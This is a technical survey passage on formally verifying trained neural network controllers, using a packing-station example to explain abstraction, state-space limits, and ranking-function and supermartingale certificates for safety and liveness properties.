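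| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Time | BDD nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 12% | about 0 s | 288 |
| 16 | 32 | 29% | 0.8 s | 18,864 |
| 16 | 64 and 32 | 25% | 28 s | 17,636 |
| 36 | 15 and 10 | 27% | 3 hours | 153 million |
| 64 | 10 | 49% | over 8 hours | – |

A controller with eight sensor readings of eight bits each already has 64 inputs. BDD4BNN handled networks with 784 inputs, but only for images close to a given one. For one such network, with 180 hidden neurons, it took less than seven seconds to cover the roughly 16 billion images that differ from a given one in at most four pixels.

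In a game, the diagrams only have to be correct on reachable states, so a solver could use the tool to compile the network for the initial states, then compute their successors and extend the diagrams to the new states. Whether this works depends on how regular the reachable set is, and we cannot learn that from the experiments with images.

Restricting the network's connections also helps. Shi and colleagues compiled networks with 256 inputs in which each neuron in the early layers sees only a small patch of the image. One network that distinguished 0 from 1 with 98.7% accuracy compiled to a sentential decision diagram with 5,900 nodes. These diagrams generalise BDDs and can be exponentially smaller, but still support "and", "or" and "not".

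Another option is to leave the network as a formula. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska et al., 2018) gave the first exact Boolean formula for a deep network. The formula is easy to write down, and a SAT solver can search it for a single bad input. But the fixpoint computations of a parity-game solver operate on complete sets of states, which a SAT solver does not provide directly.

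### Grouping states into cells

Most controllers are not binarised, and their inputs often have too many values to list. For these controllers, a program can divide the state space into cells and use a network verifier to find which actions the controller might take in each cell.

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduces *policy predicate abstraction*, which defines the cells by predicates, which are linear conditions such as *x* ≤ *y*. Two states are in the same cell if they satisfy the same predicates. The abstraction has a move from cell *c* to cell *c*′ if the network's chosen action can lead from at least one state in *c* to a state in *c*′. An SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to arithmetic, checks whether such a state exists in *c*.

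Each query covers a single decision of the network. Bounded model checking, which looks for violations within a fixed number of steps, needs one copy of the network per step in the same formula, so its queries soon become too large. Even a single decision can be difficult to check, because in the networks that Vinzent and colleagues use, each neuron outputs the larger of its weighted input and zero, which gives the solver two cases to consider per neuron.

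The variables in this method are bounded integers. For continuous variables, *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) repeatedly splits a region until the network always or never chooses a given action in each part, or until the parts reach a minimum size. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extends this to controllers that choose actions at random, by computing lower and upper bounds on each action's probability in each part. Both methods cover only a fixed number of steps, so they cannot show that something happens infinitely often.

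The available verifiers limit which networks this approach can handle. According to Marzari and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, one of the leading tools, covers standard, convolutional and recurrent networks. It gives weaker guarantees for transformers and isn't ready for use on trained transformer controllers.

A designer can also choose the cells before training and give the network only the current cell as its input. The network then takes the same action everywhere in a cell, so one query per cell is enough.

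### Why the abstraction is sound

Every real run passes through a sequence of cells, and the abstraction has a move for each step of the run, so every real run has a corresponding path in the abstraction. If all states within each cell have the same priority, that path has the same priorities as the run. Then, if every path in the abstraction satisfies the specification, every real run does too, whether the specification concerns safety or liveness.

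The abstraction usually also has extra paths. These don't make the result unsound, because with a fixed controller only Odd has choices, and extra moves can only help Odd. For the same reason, a verifier that cannot determine whether an action is possible in a cell can treat it as possible. If Even also had choices, an extra move for Even could make a game that Even loses appear to be a win.

A model built from recorded runs offers no such guarantee, because the graph omits any move that never occurred in the recordings, and Odd may need that move to win. In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the completeness of such data limits model checking, and they combine model checking with a deliberate search for failures.

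### False loops

The extra paths can make a correct controller fail the check, and this happens much more easily with liveness than with safety. For example, controller B always uses the slow lane. Merging v1 (order waiting) and v5 (slow lane) into one cell *M* respects the priorities, because both states have priority 1.

| | Real station with controller B | After merging v1 and v5 |
|---|---|---|
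| Moves | v0 → v0, v0 → v1, v1 → v5, v5 → v0 | v0 → v0, v0 → *M*, *M* → *M*, *M* → v0 |
| Never broken | yes | yes |
| Idle infinitely often | yes | no |

In the abstraction, the real move from v1 to v5 has become a loop from *M* to itself. Odd can follow this loop forever, so the abstract station never becomes idle, although the real station is idle again two steps after each order arrives. The safety result doesn't change, because the loop leads to no new cells.

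We cannot avoid such loops by choosing the cells more cleverly. Suppose a run can pass through *N* states before it reaches the idle state. If these states lie in fewer than *N* cells, the run visits some cell twice, and the abstraction contains a loop that never passes through idle. An abstraction that proves the liveness property therefore needs at least as many cells as there are states in the longest wait for idle.

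For example, suppose a conveyor counts down from 1,000 to 0 after each order and then becomes idle. Two cells, one for the allowed values and one for the rest, are enough to prove that the counter never exceeds 1,000. An abstraction of this kind needs 1,000 cells for the positive values alone to prove that the conveyor always becomes idle again. If a wait can be arbitrarily long but always ends, no finite number of cells is enough. A proof then needs extra information, such as the fact that the counter decreases at every step.

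Merging states can also produce false safety violations, but only if an extra path leads to an unsafe cell. A program can often remove these violations with a few more predicates.

### Refining the cells

When the abstraction contains a violation, the verifier must check whether the real system can produce it. If it can't, the verifier splits some cells and tries again. This procedure, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, is standard for ordinary programs. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) adapted it to neural controllers in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. Previously, users had to supply the predicates for these controllers by hand.

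Suppose parcels at the packing station have sizes from 1 to 10. A network sends parcels of size up to 4 down the fast lane and larger ones down the slow lane. If the fast lane jams, the network clears it when the parcel's size is at most 6, but would force it if the parcel were larger. No parcel larger than 4 enters the fast lane, so the network never forces the lane and never breaks the station.

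If the abstraction ignores sizes, it contains a path from the idle state through a jam to the broken station. The refinement goes as follows:

1. The program looks for a real path of this form without considering the network. It finds one with a parcel of size 3, since the station does allow the controller to force the lane.
2. It runs the network along this path. After the jam, the network clears the lane, so the path is false.
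3. It looks up why the abstraction contained the move to the broken station, and finds a state where the network does force the lane, say with a parcel of size 8.
4. It adds the predicate *size* < 8, which separates the two states.

The next round fails in the same way with size 7, so the program adds the predicate *size* < 7. The network now clears every jam in the cell for sizes below 7, and no larger parcel enters the fast lane, so the program has proved with two predicates that the station never breaks.

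Vinzent and colleagues call step 4 witness splitting. They also tried separating the state in step 2 from all other states. This was faster on some easy problems but solved three fewer problems overall. Both versions always terminate, because every round separates at least two states that shared a cell and the system has finitely many states.

A false loop is harder to recognise than a false path. On the merged station, a program following the loop from *M* to *M* gets stuck in v5 when it attempts the loop twice, and can split the cell there. On the conveyor, it can follow the loop 999 times before it gets stuck. Each split then removes only a little of the loop, and the splitting continues until every counter value has its own cell. The refinement by Vinzent and colleagues handles only safety.

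### Results for neural controllers

The 2023 experiments used 27 networks, each with two hidden layers, that had learned to stack blocks, solve sliding-tile puzzles or deliver packages across a bridge with limited capacity. Each run had a limit of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Not decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 32 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
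| 64 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

For comparison, Vinzent and colleagues also encoded each network in the input language of nuXmv, a general model checker. Its algorithms found violations in all six unsafe controllers, sometimes faster than the new tool, but proved none of the others safe.

With too few predicates, the cells are large and each query about the network is slow, but the number of cells grows very rapidly as predicates are added. Most of the successful runs ended with fewer than about 80 predicates, and the largest needed 128.

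*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) reports that the approach also requires access to the network's weights and a formal model of the environment, and that many of its optimisations work only for one type of neuron.

Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, added probabilities to the environment. Their tool computes bounds on the probability that a controller reaches an unsafe state if an adversary makes every choice that is not random. The networks again had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. The tool finished within 12 hours in 16 of 32 cases. In ten of those 16, this probability was at least 0.95. For one controller with 64 neurons per layer, it was between 0.17 and 0.19.

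The 2026 paper also tested five probabilistic model checkers, including Storm and PRISM with their BDD engines, on direct encodings of the networks. They ran out of time or memory on every problem except one, which Storm solved by listing the states. Encoding an ordinary network directly in the model and relying on a BDD package to handle it is therefore not promising, even for networks of this size.

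### Memory and unobserved state

A recurrent network keeps an internal vector that it updates with each observation, so its action can depend on the past. The vector then has to be part of the game's state. Take the controller that tries the fast lane first and switches to the slow lane after a jam. It needs one bit, which is set when the lane jams and reset when the station becomes idle. Adding this bit to the six states of the station gives 12 combinations, of which the closed loop reaches six:

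(v0, 0), (v1, 0), (v2, 0), (v3, 1), (v1, 1), (v5, 1).

Every cycle through these states passes through v0, so the controller meets the specification. If the encoding leaves out the bit, it merges (v1, 0) with (v1, 1), and the loop through v1, v2 and v3 reappears. The controller then fails the check because of a jam it would respond to correctly.

A recurrent network may store 64 numbers of 32 bits each, which allows 2²⁰⁴⁸ different memories. A program can group these into cells like any other variables, with the same risk of false loops, or it can replace the network with a finite-state controller. Marzari and colleagues list a 2021 method by Carr and colleagues that uses such controllers for recurrent networks. As with decision trees, a proof about the replacement applies to the original only if the two always behave alike. A controller without recurrence that receives its last few observations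 as input also has a memory, so the state must include those observations.

Facts the controller cannot observe are easier to handle. The game's state includes them but the network's input does not, so two states that look the same to the controller always belong to the same set *C*ₐ. With noisy sensors, one state can produce several observations and therefore belong to several of these sets, and Odd chooses the observation. For example, if a faulty camera can mistake a jam for a waiting order, the state v3 gets the moves for both readings.

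Checking a controller that observes only part of the state is still a search for a bad cycle, because the solver uses the whole state. Finding a new controller with the same limited sensors is much harder, because it must choose one action that works in all the states those sensors can't distinguish.

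## How large a system can be checked before the number of states becomes unmanageable?

A checking program has to cover every state the closed loop can reach, whether it lists states one by one, groups them into cells or stores them in decision diagrams. The largest successful check of a trained controller described below covered 1.8 million states, while a system with a robot among four moving obstacles can have ten trillion.

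### Where the states come from

A state of the closed loop consists of a value for each variable of the environment, a state of the specification automaton and the contents of the controller's memory. The number of possible states is the product of the number of values each of these can take, so it grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Suppose a robot and four moving obstacles share a grid of 20 × 20 cells. Each of the five can be in any of the 400 cells, so there are 400⁵, or about 10¹³, combined positions. An automaton with ten states raises the total to about 10¹⁴ states. Storing one bit per state would take about 13 terabytes, and small changes to the model greatly increase the number of states.

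| Change to the model | Multiplies the states by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One bit of controller memory | 2 | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| A fifth obstacle | 400 | 4.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| A deadline of 1,000 steps in the specification | up to 1,000 | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Cells half as wide | 4⁵ = 1,024 | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| A controller that also sees every object's previous position | up to 5⁵ = 3,125 | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ |

The last row assumes that an object stays in its cell or moves to a neighbouring one, so it has at most five possible previous positions. The narrower cells show the effect of sensor precision, because the model has to distinguish smaller differences in position if the controller reacts to them.

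The size of the automaton depends on the kind of requirement. If a robot must visit *k* places infinitely often, *k* + 1 states are enough, because the automaton only has to track which place comes next. Checking that the robot visits each of *k* places at least once, in any order, takes 2ᵏ states, because the automaton has to track which places the robot has already visited. For ten places, that is 11 states versus 1,024. The office robot that Manganaris and colleagues describe has both kinds of requirement. Its two recurring visits need three states, the single visit to the break room doubles that to six, and a violation of the conference-room rule adds a seventh.

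In the grid example, the automaton contributes a factor of ten and the four obstacles contribute a factor of 26 billion.

### What a decision diagram can hold

In the grid example, each of the ten coordinates is between 0 and 19 and takes five bits, and the automaton's state takes four, so a state of the whole system takes 54 bits. A BDD for the set of all 10¹⁴ states only has to test that each coordinate is below 20 and that the number encoding the automaton's state is below 10. Each test takes three nodes, so the diagram has 33 inner nodes and two leaves.

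Conditions that link several objects need larger diagrams. Suppose no two of five objects may share a cell, and the diagram tests their positions one after another. Before testing the last position, it needs a separate node for each set of four cells the other objects can occupy, because each set leaves different cells free for the last object. There are 1.05 billion such sets, so the diagram needs more than a billion nodes.

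A different order avoids this. If the diagram reads the first bit of all five *x*-coordinates, then the second bit of all five, and so on, it mainly has to record which objects agree in every bit so far. It then needs fewer than 1.4 million nodes.

But the program has to use the same variable order for every diagram it combines, and the transition relation may need a different order. If the obstacles move independently, placing all of one obstacle's bits before the next obstacle's keeps the relation's diagram small, because the total node count is the sum of the counts for each obstacle. If the order interleaves the obstacles' bits, the diagram has to track every obstacle's move at once, and the counts multiply.

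A trained controller makes the relation harder to store, because the robot's next move can depend on all the obstacles' positions at once. For any fixed robot cell, the obstacle positions for which the network moves the robot left form a set over 40 bits. Fixing variables in the diagram for the robot's moves gives the diagram for this set, and fixing variables never makes a BDD larger, so the full diagram is at least as large as the one for the set. Training doesn't ensure that such sets are regular, and a set over 40 bits with no regularity needs on the order of 2⁴⁰/40 nodes, or 27 billion. Real controllers are presumably more regular, but Zhang and colleagues needed 153 million nodes for a small binarised network with 36 inputs.

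The sets that arise during solving can also be larger than the set of states the program starts with. When the program computes the attractor to a collision, each round adds positions that depend on the distances between objects and on how the controller would respond. Each predecessor computation also has to combine the diagram for such a set with the diagram for the transition relation. Combining two diagrams of 100,000 nodes each can produce one with up to ten billion nodes. The result is usually much smaller, but the largest diagram produced during solving has to fit in memory. On the 7 × 5 Connect Four board, Kant and van de Pol's tool could store the reachable states but ran out of memory while solving the game.

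### Sizes reached with learned controllers

Most of the available state counts come from *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) and its successors. COOL-MC connects trained networks to the model checker Storm and builds the model by querying the network in every state it reaches.

In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied the method to a network that schedules maintenance for three bridges over 20 years. The table compares the full models, which contain every available action, with the models under the trained controller.

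| Task | Full model: states | Full model: transitions | With controller: states | With controller: transitions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 | 5 s |
| Crazy Climber (Atari game) | 57,344 | 499,712 | 8,193 | 32,772 | 3 min |
| Three bridges | 156,579 | 50.9 million | 27,856 | 227,468 | 51 s |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1.08 million | 119 million | 1.00 million | 29 million | 56 min |
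| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 | 1.89 million | 212 million | 1.77 million | 52 million | 70 min |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3.15 million | 360 million | 2.99 million | 89 million | failed |

The collision tests ran on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. Storm could not handle the full model even for the 10 × 10 grid. For the 12 × 12 grid, the tool built the controller's model in 110 minutes, but the check then failed.

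In the collision task, an agent must avoid two obstacles. The number of states under the controller is exactly the cube of the number of cells, for example 100³ on the 10 × 10 grid, so the agent and obstacles reach every combination of positions. Fixing the controller removes three quarters of the transitions but only about 7% of the states.

On the two larger grids, the tool built about 450 states per second. At that rate, the example with four obstacles on a 20 × 20 grid would take about 720 years, even without counting the automaton's states. Faster hardware and querying the network for many states at once could greatly shorten this, but each further obstacle multiplies the number of states by 400.

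The size of the network matters much less, because the tool only evaluates it. The bridge controller has four hidden layers of 512 neurons, while the networks that Vinzent and colleagues checked by predicate abstraction had two layers of at most 64. Their method has to reason about all the states in a cell at once, so it combines state-space explosion with the difficulty of analysing single decisions. In one task with four blocks, proving safety took 370 seconds for a controller with 16 neurons per layer, 604 seconds with 32 and 25,082 seconds with 64. The environment was the same each time, but differences in the controllers' behaviour may also have affected the times. Vinzent and colleagues' tool solved seven fewer problems without a rule for first exploring the cells that looked closest to an unsafe state.

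Vinzent and colleagues give no state counts for these tasks, because their method never lists the states. They report that listing them would be infeasible.

### Safety and liveness in these checks

Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, used the same tool on small networks whose weights a language model had written. In one task, a taxi has to complete two or three jobs without running out of fuel.

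| Kind of property | Example | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | probability that a bridge fails | 27,856 states |
| Time until a safety violation | expected number of steps before a collision | 1.77 million states |
| Something good happens once | the taxi completes three jobs | 16,496 states before fixing the controller |
| Something good happens infinitely often | none | – |

The predicate-abstraction studies also checked only safety properties. "Completes three jobs" is a liveness property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, but the check ends once the taxi has completed the jobs. A requirement such as "idle infinitely often", by contrast, concerns the whole infinite run.

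Such checks are missing, but they might not take too long. Once a program has built the graph of reachable states, it can find bad cycles in time roughly proportional to the number of transitions. On the 11 × 11 grid, building the model took 3,909 seconds and checking it took 314, so a search for cycles would probably add little to the total. But the search could require a larger graph. The tool stops exploring wherever the answer to a query is already clear, which is why the four basic queries about the bridge controller needed between 5,174 and 27,856 states. A recurrence property usually depends on what happens later, so the tool can stop in fewer places.

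None of these studies ran a parity-game solver on a trained controller, and the comparison by Marzari and colleagues includes no parity-game solvers. Majumdar, Mallik, Schmuck and Soudjani use finite parity games to construct controllers for continuous systems, not to check trained ones.

The closest evidence for symbolic methods is that the BDD engines in Storm and PRISM failed on the networks that Vinzent and colleagues encoded directly in the model. But these engines had to work through the network's arithmetic neuron by neuron, so their failure is little evidence about how a solver would perform if it received the controller's decisions as already-built decision diagrams.

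In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues judge that checking LTL specifications is intractable for systems with many dimensions or long time horizons. They explain that the product of the system and the automaton can be exponentially larger than the system. They also call scalability the main bottleneck for checks over many steps, and note that such checks have no standard benchmarks.

The exponential growth comes from translating the formula into an automaton, but for short specifications the automaton may multiply the number of states by only a small factor. A long horizon does not by itself make checking harder, because searching a finite graph for cycles covers runs of every length without extra computation, unless the specification or the environment contains a clock. The horizon does matter for methods that unroll the system step by step or let approximation errors build up.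 The number of dimensions is the more general obstacle because it affects every method that has to cover the state space.

### Exploring only what the controller reaches

The savings from building only the reachable states vary widely. In the taxi task, the controller reaches one state in 34. For the bridges, it reaches one in six, with 224 times fewer transitions. In the collision task, it reaches almost every state.

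The difference depends on how much of the state the controller influences. A taxi that refuels in time never enters most of the low-fuel states, but the robot's controller has no control over where the obstacles move. Even if it kept the robot on a fixed patrol of 40 cells, the grid example would still have 40 × 400⁴, or about 10¹², positions.

Building only the states that the controller can reach loses no precision, because the other states don't affect the result. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) tested this on a treatment model small enough to check in full, and found the results for the controller consistent with the bounds from the full model. But COOL-MC requires discrete states and actions and a controller without memory. The result also applies only to that controller and the chosen initial states, so a retrained controller has to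 be checked again from the start.

Giving the controller less precise observations does not necessarily make the model smaller. Gross rounded the condition of one bridge from ten levels to three before passing it to the network. The check still used the original ten levels because the bridge's further decay depends on its exact condition. The probability of a failure stayed at about 3.5%.

Results from a smaller version of a task may not hold for the full version. In Gross's tests, all six taxi networks completed two jobs with probability 1. With three jobs, four of the same networks still completed them all with probability 1, but the other two did so with probability 0. The two-job model could not show these failures because it ended after the second job.

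### Splitting the system into parts

If ten packing stations don't affect each other and each controller observes only its own station, we can check them separately, using ten models of six states each instead of one with 60 million. Proving "never broken" for each station then proves it for the whole system.

For "idle infinitely often", checking each station separately is enough only if we assume that every station moves infinitely often. Without this assumption, when one station moves at a time, a station with a waiting order may never move again. The complete system can then violate the requirement even though each station passes its own check.

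The robot and its obstacles are harder to separate. "No collision with any obstacle" splits into four requirements, and a model with the robot and one obstacle has only 160,000 states. But the controller's actions depend on all four obstacles, so a sound check has to allow every action it might take for some positions of the other three. Trying all 64 million combinations of those positions for every state would require the original 10¹³ queries again, so we would need a network verifier. The check may also report false collisions, because it allows reactions to obstacles that could not be there.

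Ignoring the other obstacles is especially misleading when checking liveness. One obstacle may not be able to keep the robot from its charging station, but four can surround the robot and block every move. All four small models would then pass, even though the robot can be stuck forever when all the obstacles are present.

We can sometimes handle interaction by proving each part correct under assumptions about the others, but circular assumptions that work for safety can fail for liveness. Suppose each of two robots stays on its own side of a room at the next step if the other has stayed on its side so far. If both start on their own sides, then by induction they stay there forever. Now suppose instead that each robot eventually enters a corridor if the other eventually does. Both statements are true if neither robot ever enters, so they don't prove that either one does.

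Marzari and colleagues point out that when controllers in a team act on their own observations, each can be checked separately and in parallel. It remains an open question when these separate checks are enough to guarantee the safety of the whole team.

### Using symmetry

If the four obstacles behave identically, we can treat all states that differ only by swapping obstacles as one. This leaves 1.08 billion arrangements of the obstacles instead of 25.6 billion, and 4.3 × 10¹¹ positions when the robot is included. It reduces the number of states by a factor of almost 24, the number of ways to order four objects. With ten identical obstacles, the reduction could reach a factor of 3.6 million, but the total number of states would also be far larger.

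The controller has to be symmetric as well. A network that receives the obstacles' positions in a fixed order may turn left in one state and right in another that differs only in which obstacle is where. Merging these states would hide one of the behaviours. A simple solution is to sort the positions before they enter the network, both in the check and in operation. The specification must not distinguish the obstacles either. It can require that the robot never hits an obstacle, but not that obstacle 3 returns to its dock infinitely often, because the merged states no longer record which obstacle is number 3.

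### Agents built on language models

An agent that uses a language model to browse the web or write software has no finite model of this kind. Its memory includes the text in its context, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of just 1,000 tokens. As the text grows, the agent rarely returns to the same state, so a program cannot look for cycles without first deciding which texts to treat as equivalent. The environment is an even greater problem because it consists of websites, programs and people, and nobody can list their possible states or every way they might respond to an action. An abstraction would have to cover all these responses to support a proof, and its designers would also have to define which states count as the agent having done something wrong.

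Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) checked language models as controllers in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, but only in small environments that already had a complete model. Each prompt described the current state without any history, and a fixed random seed made the answers repeatable. The resulting models had between 4 and 691 states. Querying the language model took most of the time. One small reasoning model needed 15,276 seconds for 17 states, about 15 minutes per state.

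A language model can also write the controller instead of acting as one, as in the taxi networks above. The finished network takes ten numbers as input and has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, so the check doesn't depend on the language model or its context. In one run, a language model edited a network to match a list of optimal actions and raised its accuracy from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the check showed that the probability of meeting the fuel requirement had fallen from 1 to 0. The language model received this result and corrected the network in one more attempt.

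## Can liveness be proved without enumerating the states?

A program can prove liveness without listing the states if it finds a formula for a number that falls at every step until the required event happens. For the conveyor that counts down from 1,000 and then becomes idle, an abstraction needs 1,000 cells. A much shorter proof uses the counter as that number, since each step lowers it by one and it cannot fall below zero. The same argument works however high the counter starts.

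### Progress measures

Jurdziński (2000), in *Small Progress Measures for Solving Parity Games*, used rankings of this kind to solve parity games. A parity game can have several odd priorities, so each state gets a tuple of numbers, with one entry per odd priority, from the highest to the lowest. For a move from a state of priority *p*, we compare the tuples of the two states like words in a dictionary, ignoring the entries for priorities below *p*:

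- If *p* is odd, the tuple must fall.
- If *p* is even, the tuple must not rise.

(This version fits the convention that the highest recurring priority decides, which Srivathsan's lecture notes, *Solving parity games using progress measures*, also use.)

Suppose only Odd has choices, and every move from a ranked state satisfies this condition and leads to another ranked state. Then Even wins from every ranked state. If Odd could reach a cycle whose highest priority was an odd number *p*, the entries for *p* and above would never rise along the cycle and would fall at least once. The play would return to the same state with a smaller tuple, which is impossible.

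Conversely, if no cycle has an odd highest priority, a ranking exists. Its entry for an odd priority *p* can be the largest number of states of priority *p* that a play can visit before it reaches a higher priority. This number is finite because visiting the same state of priority *p* twice before then would complete a cycle whose highest priority is *p*.

In a two-player game, each of Even's ranked states needs only one move that satisfies the condition. Choosing these moves gives Even a winning positional strategy.

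The odd priorities on the packing station are 3 and 1. The broken state v4 gets no rank because it has a loop at priority 3, so its tuple would have to be smaller than itself. The entry for priority 3 can be 0 in all other states, which leaves one number per state. The ranks for controller B, which always takes the slow lane, are as follows.

| State | Rank | Possible next states and their ranks |
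|---|---|---|
| v0 (idle) | 0 | v0 (0), v1 (2) |
| v5 (slow lane) | 1 | v0 (0) |
| v1 (order waiting) | 2 | v5 (1) |
| v3 (jammed) | 3 | v1 (2) |
| v2 (fast lane) | 4 | v0 (0), v3 (3) |

The rank falls at every step until the station is idle. It may rise again when an order arrives, because v0 has priority 2 and the comparison ignores the entry for priority 1. Each state's rank is the round in which it joined Even's attractor to v0. Controller A has no such ranking, because the rank would have to fall forever around its loop through v1, v2 and v3.

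The ranking proves both halves of the specification. No move leads from a ranked state to v4, so the station never breaks, and because the ranks fall, it keeps becoming idle.

Jurdziński's algorithm starts with every tuple set to zeros and raises the tuples wherever the condition fails. With *n* states and *d* priorities, the number of possible tuples can grow like *n* to the power *d*/2. *Succinct progress measures for solving parity games* (Jurdziński and Lazić, 2017) combined this method with the counting technique from the first quasipolynomial algorithm. Like the original, the combined algorithm assigns a tuple to every state.

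Checking a ranking is much easier than finding one, because a program can check each move separately instead of searching for cycles. If a formula gives the ranks, a solver can check all moves in one query.

### Training a network to output the rank

Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, used a small neural network as the formula. Their method works as follows:

1. Translate the negation of the specification into a Büchi automaton, which accepts exactly the runs that violate the specification, and combine it with the system.
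2. Simulate short runs from random states and record the transitions.
3. Train the network until its output never rises on a recorded transition, and falls by at least a fixed margin on every transition that leaves an accepting state.
4. Round the weights to integers and let an SMT solver search all possible transitions for one that breaks the condition.
5. If the solver finds one, add it to the data and train again. If none exists, the specification holds.

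A finite system has only finitely many ranks, so the rank cannot fall forever. Every run of the combined system therefore leaves accepting states only finitely often, so no run of the system violates the specification.

The automaton can be nondeterministic, because the ranking has to cover all its choices anyway. This avoids determinization, which can add a second exponential to the size of a parity automaton. For "idle infinitely often", the automaton guesses a moment after which the station is never idle again, and stays in an accepting state from then on. For the working states under controller B, a constant rank of 4 is enough before the guess, and the ranks in the table satisfy the condition after it.

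Giacobbe and colleagues tested the method on 194 liveness tasks from ten hardware designs, such as display controllers, timers and serial interfaces. The networks had two hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons. Within five hours per task, the method solved 93% of the tasks, compared with 80% for the better of two commercial tools, 60% for the model checker nuXmv and 29% for the model checker ABC. Training usually took less than five minutes, and the final check took longer than training on almost every task. On a serial transmitter whose data register involves no arithmetic, the symbolic tools solved each task within a few seconds, while the new method took between half a minute and half an hour.

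The solver in this method also checks unreachable states. It would reject every ranking for controller B, because the rank would have to fall forever in the broken state. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) fixes this with a threshold. Initial states must have ranks at or below the threshold, and the solver checks only transitions from states with ranks at or below it. Ranks never rise on these transitions, so no run can cross the threshold. For controller B, the threshold can be 4 and the broken state can have rank 5.

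The newer method also replaces gradient descent with an integer programming solver, which computes the network's weights from the transitions collected so far. The method starts with a linear function for each automaton state and adds neurons only if no suitable weights exist. The table shows the share of tasks each tool solved within five hours.

| Property | Tasks | 2025 method | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC | 2024 method |
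|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 92% | 100% | 95% | 100% | – |
| Liveness | 219 | 88% | 82% | 50% | 36% | 79% |
| Both combined | 209 | 82% | 74% | 62% | 46% | – |

The established tools did better on pure safety tasks, but the learned certificates did better on tasks that involved liveness. On 18% of the combined tasks, every other tool ran out of time. Linear functions alone were enough for 48% of all tasks.

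The source of a ranking doesn't matter for the proof, because the solver checks the result independently. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) uses the term "neural proof" for a proof rule together with a trained function that satisfies it. In *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026), language models propose ranking functions for program loops, and a separate check determines whether each is valid. Others can also recheck a ranking later, as in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026), which makes the automaton and the ranking function a public certificate that a system meets its specification.

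The hardware designs contained no trained controllers. Checking one would require adding the controller's network to the query in step 4. One copy would be enough because the query covers a single step, but the solver would have to handle the controller and the ranking network together. Marzari and colleagues similarly say that learned certificates in general "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

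### Ranks that fall on average

If the environment is random, the rank only has to fall on average. This is enough to certify controller A when each use of the fast lane jams with probability 0.3. Let v0 have rank 0, v2 rank 16, v1 rank 23 and v3 rank 30. The moves from v3 to v1 and from v1 to v2 each lower the rank by 7. From v2, the next rank is 0 with probability 0.7 and 30 with probability 0.3, so it averages 9, which is also a fall of 7. Therefore, A returns to the idle state infinitely often with probability 1.

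The same ranks work for any jam probability below 8/15, because the average after v2 then stays below 16. If the probability is higher but still below 1, the proof needs different ranks.

Functions like this are called supermartingale certificates. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, extended them to all ω-regular specifications, a class that includes LTL. They express a specification as pairs of sets (*R*, *T*), where a run must visit *R* only finitely often or *T* infinitely often. Each pair needs a function that is never negative and changes as follows:

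- In *R* outside *T*, it falls on average by at least a fixed amount.
- In *T*, it may rise on average by a bounded amount.
- Everywhere else, it does not rise on average.

A parity condition gives one pair for each odd priority. *R* contains the states with that priority, and *T* contains the states with higher even priorities.

Abate and colleagues fix the form of the function, for example linear, and a solver looks for coefficients that satisfy the conditions in every state. In the same query, it can find an invariant and the parameters of a simple controller. Their eleven examples took between 0.09 and 29 seconds. Almost all have a continuous state, but each specification concerns a single quantity, such as a position or a temperature. In one example, the solver took four seconds to find a controller that eventually keeps a room between 292 and 298 kelvin.

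A safety shield can make the liveness proof easier. For a specification that also required the temperature to stay below 310 kelvin, the solver took 29 seconds to find the controller, the invariant and the certificate. When a shield already enforced the limit and supplied the invariant, the search took less than five seconds.

These certificates prove that a property holds with probability 1. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) handles lower probabilities by combining two functions. One bounds the probability that a run ever leaves a safe region, and the other falls on average between visits to the goal as long as the run stays in that region.

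Their main example is a number *x* that starts between 2 and 3 and changes at each step by a random amount between −2 and 1. If it ever exceeds 100, it stays there forever. The specification requires that *x* be at most 0 infinitely often. The safety function is −9 + (5/16)*x*, and the safe region is where it is negative, which means *x* < 28.8. The function starts below −8, falls by 5/32 per step on average, and its possible changes in one step span a range of at most 1. A general bound then gives a probability of at least

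1 − exp(8 · (−8) · (5/32) / 1²) = 1 − e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.99995

of staying in the region. The tool proved the specification with probability 0.9999 in 27 seconds. The other ten tasks involved this system or a version with a controller, and took between 0.35 and 172 seconds.

Some systems meet their specification but have no certificate of this kind. For example, a gambler who wins or loses one dollar per round with equal probability goes into debt with probability 1, but the expected time until then is infinite. A rank that fell by a fixed amount on average each round would make that expected time finite, so no such rank exists.

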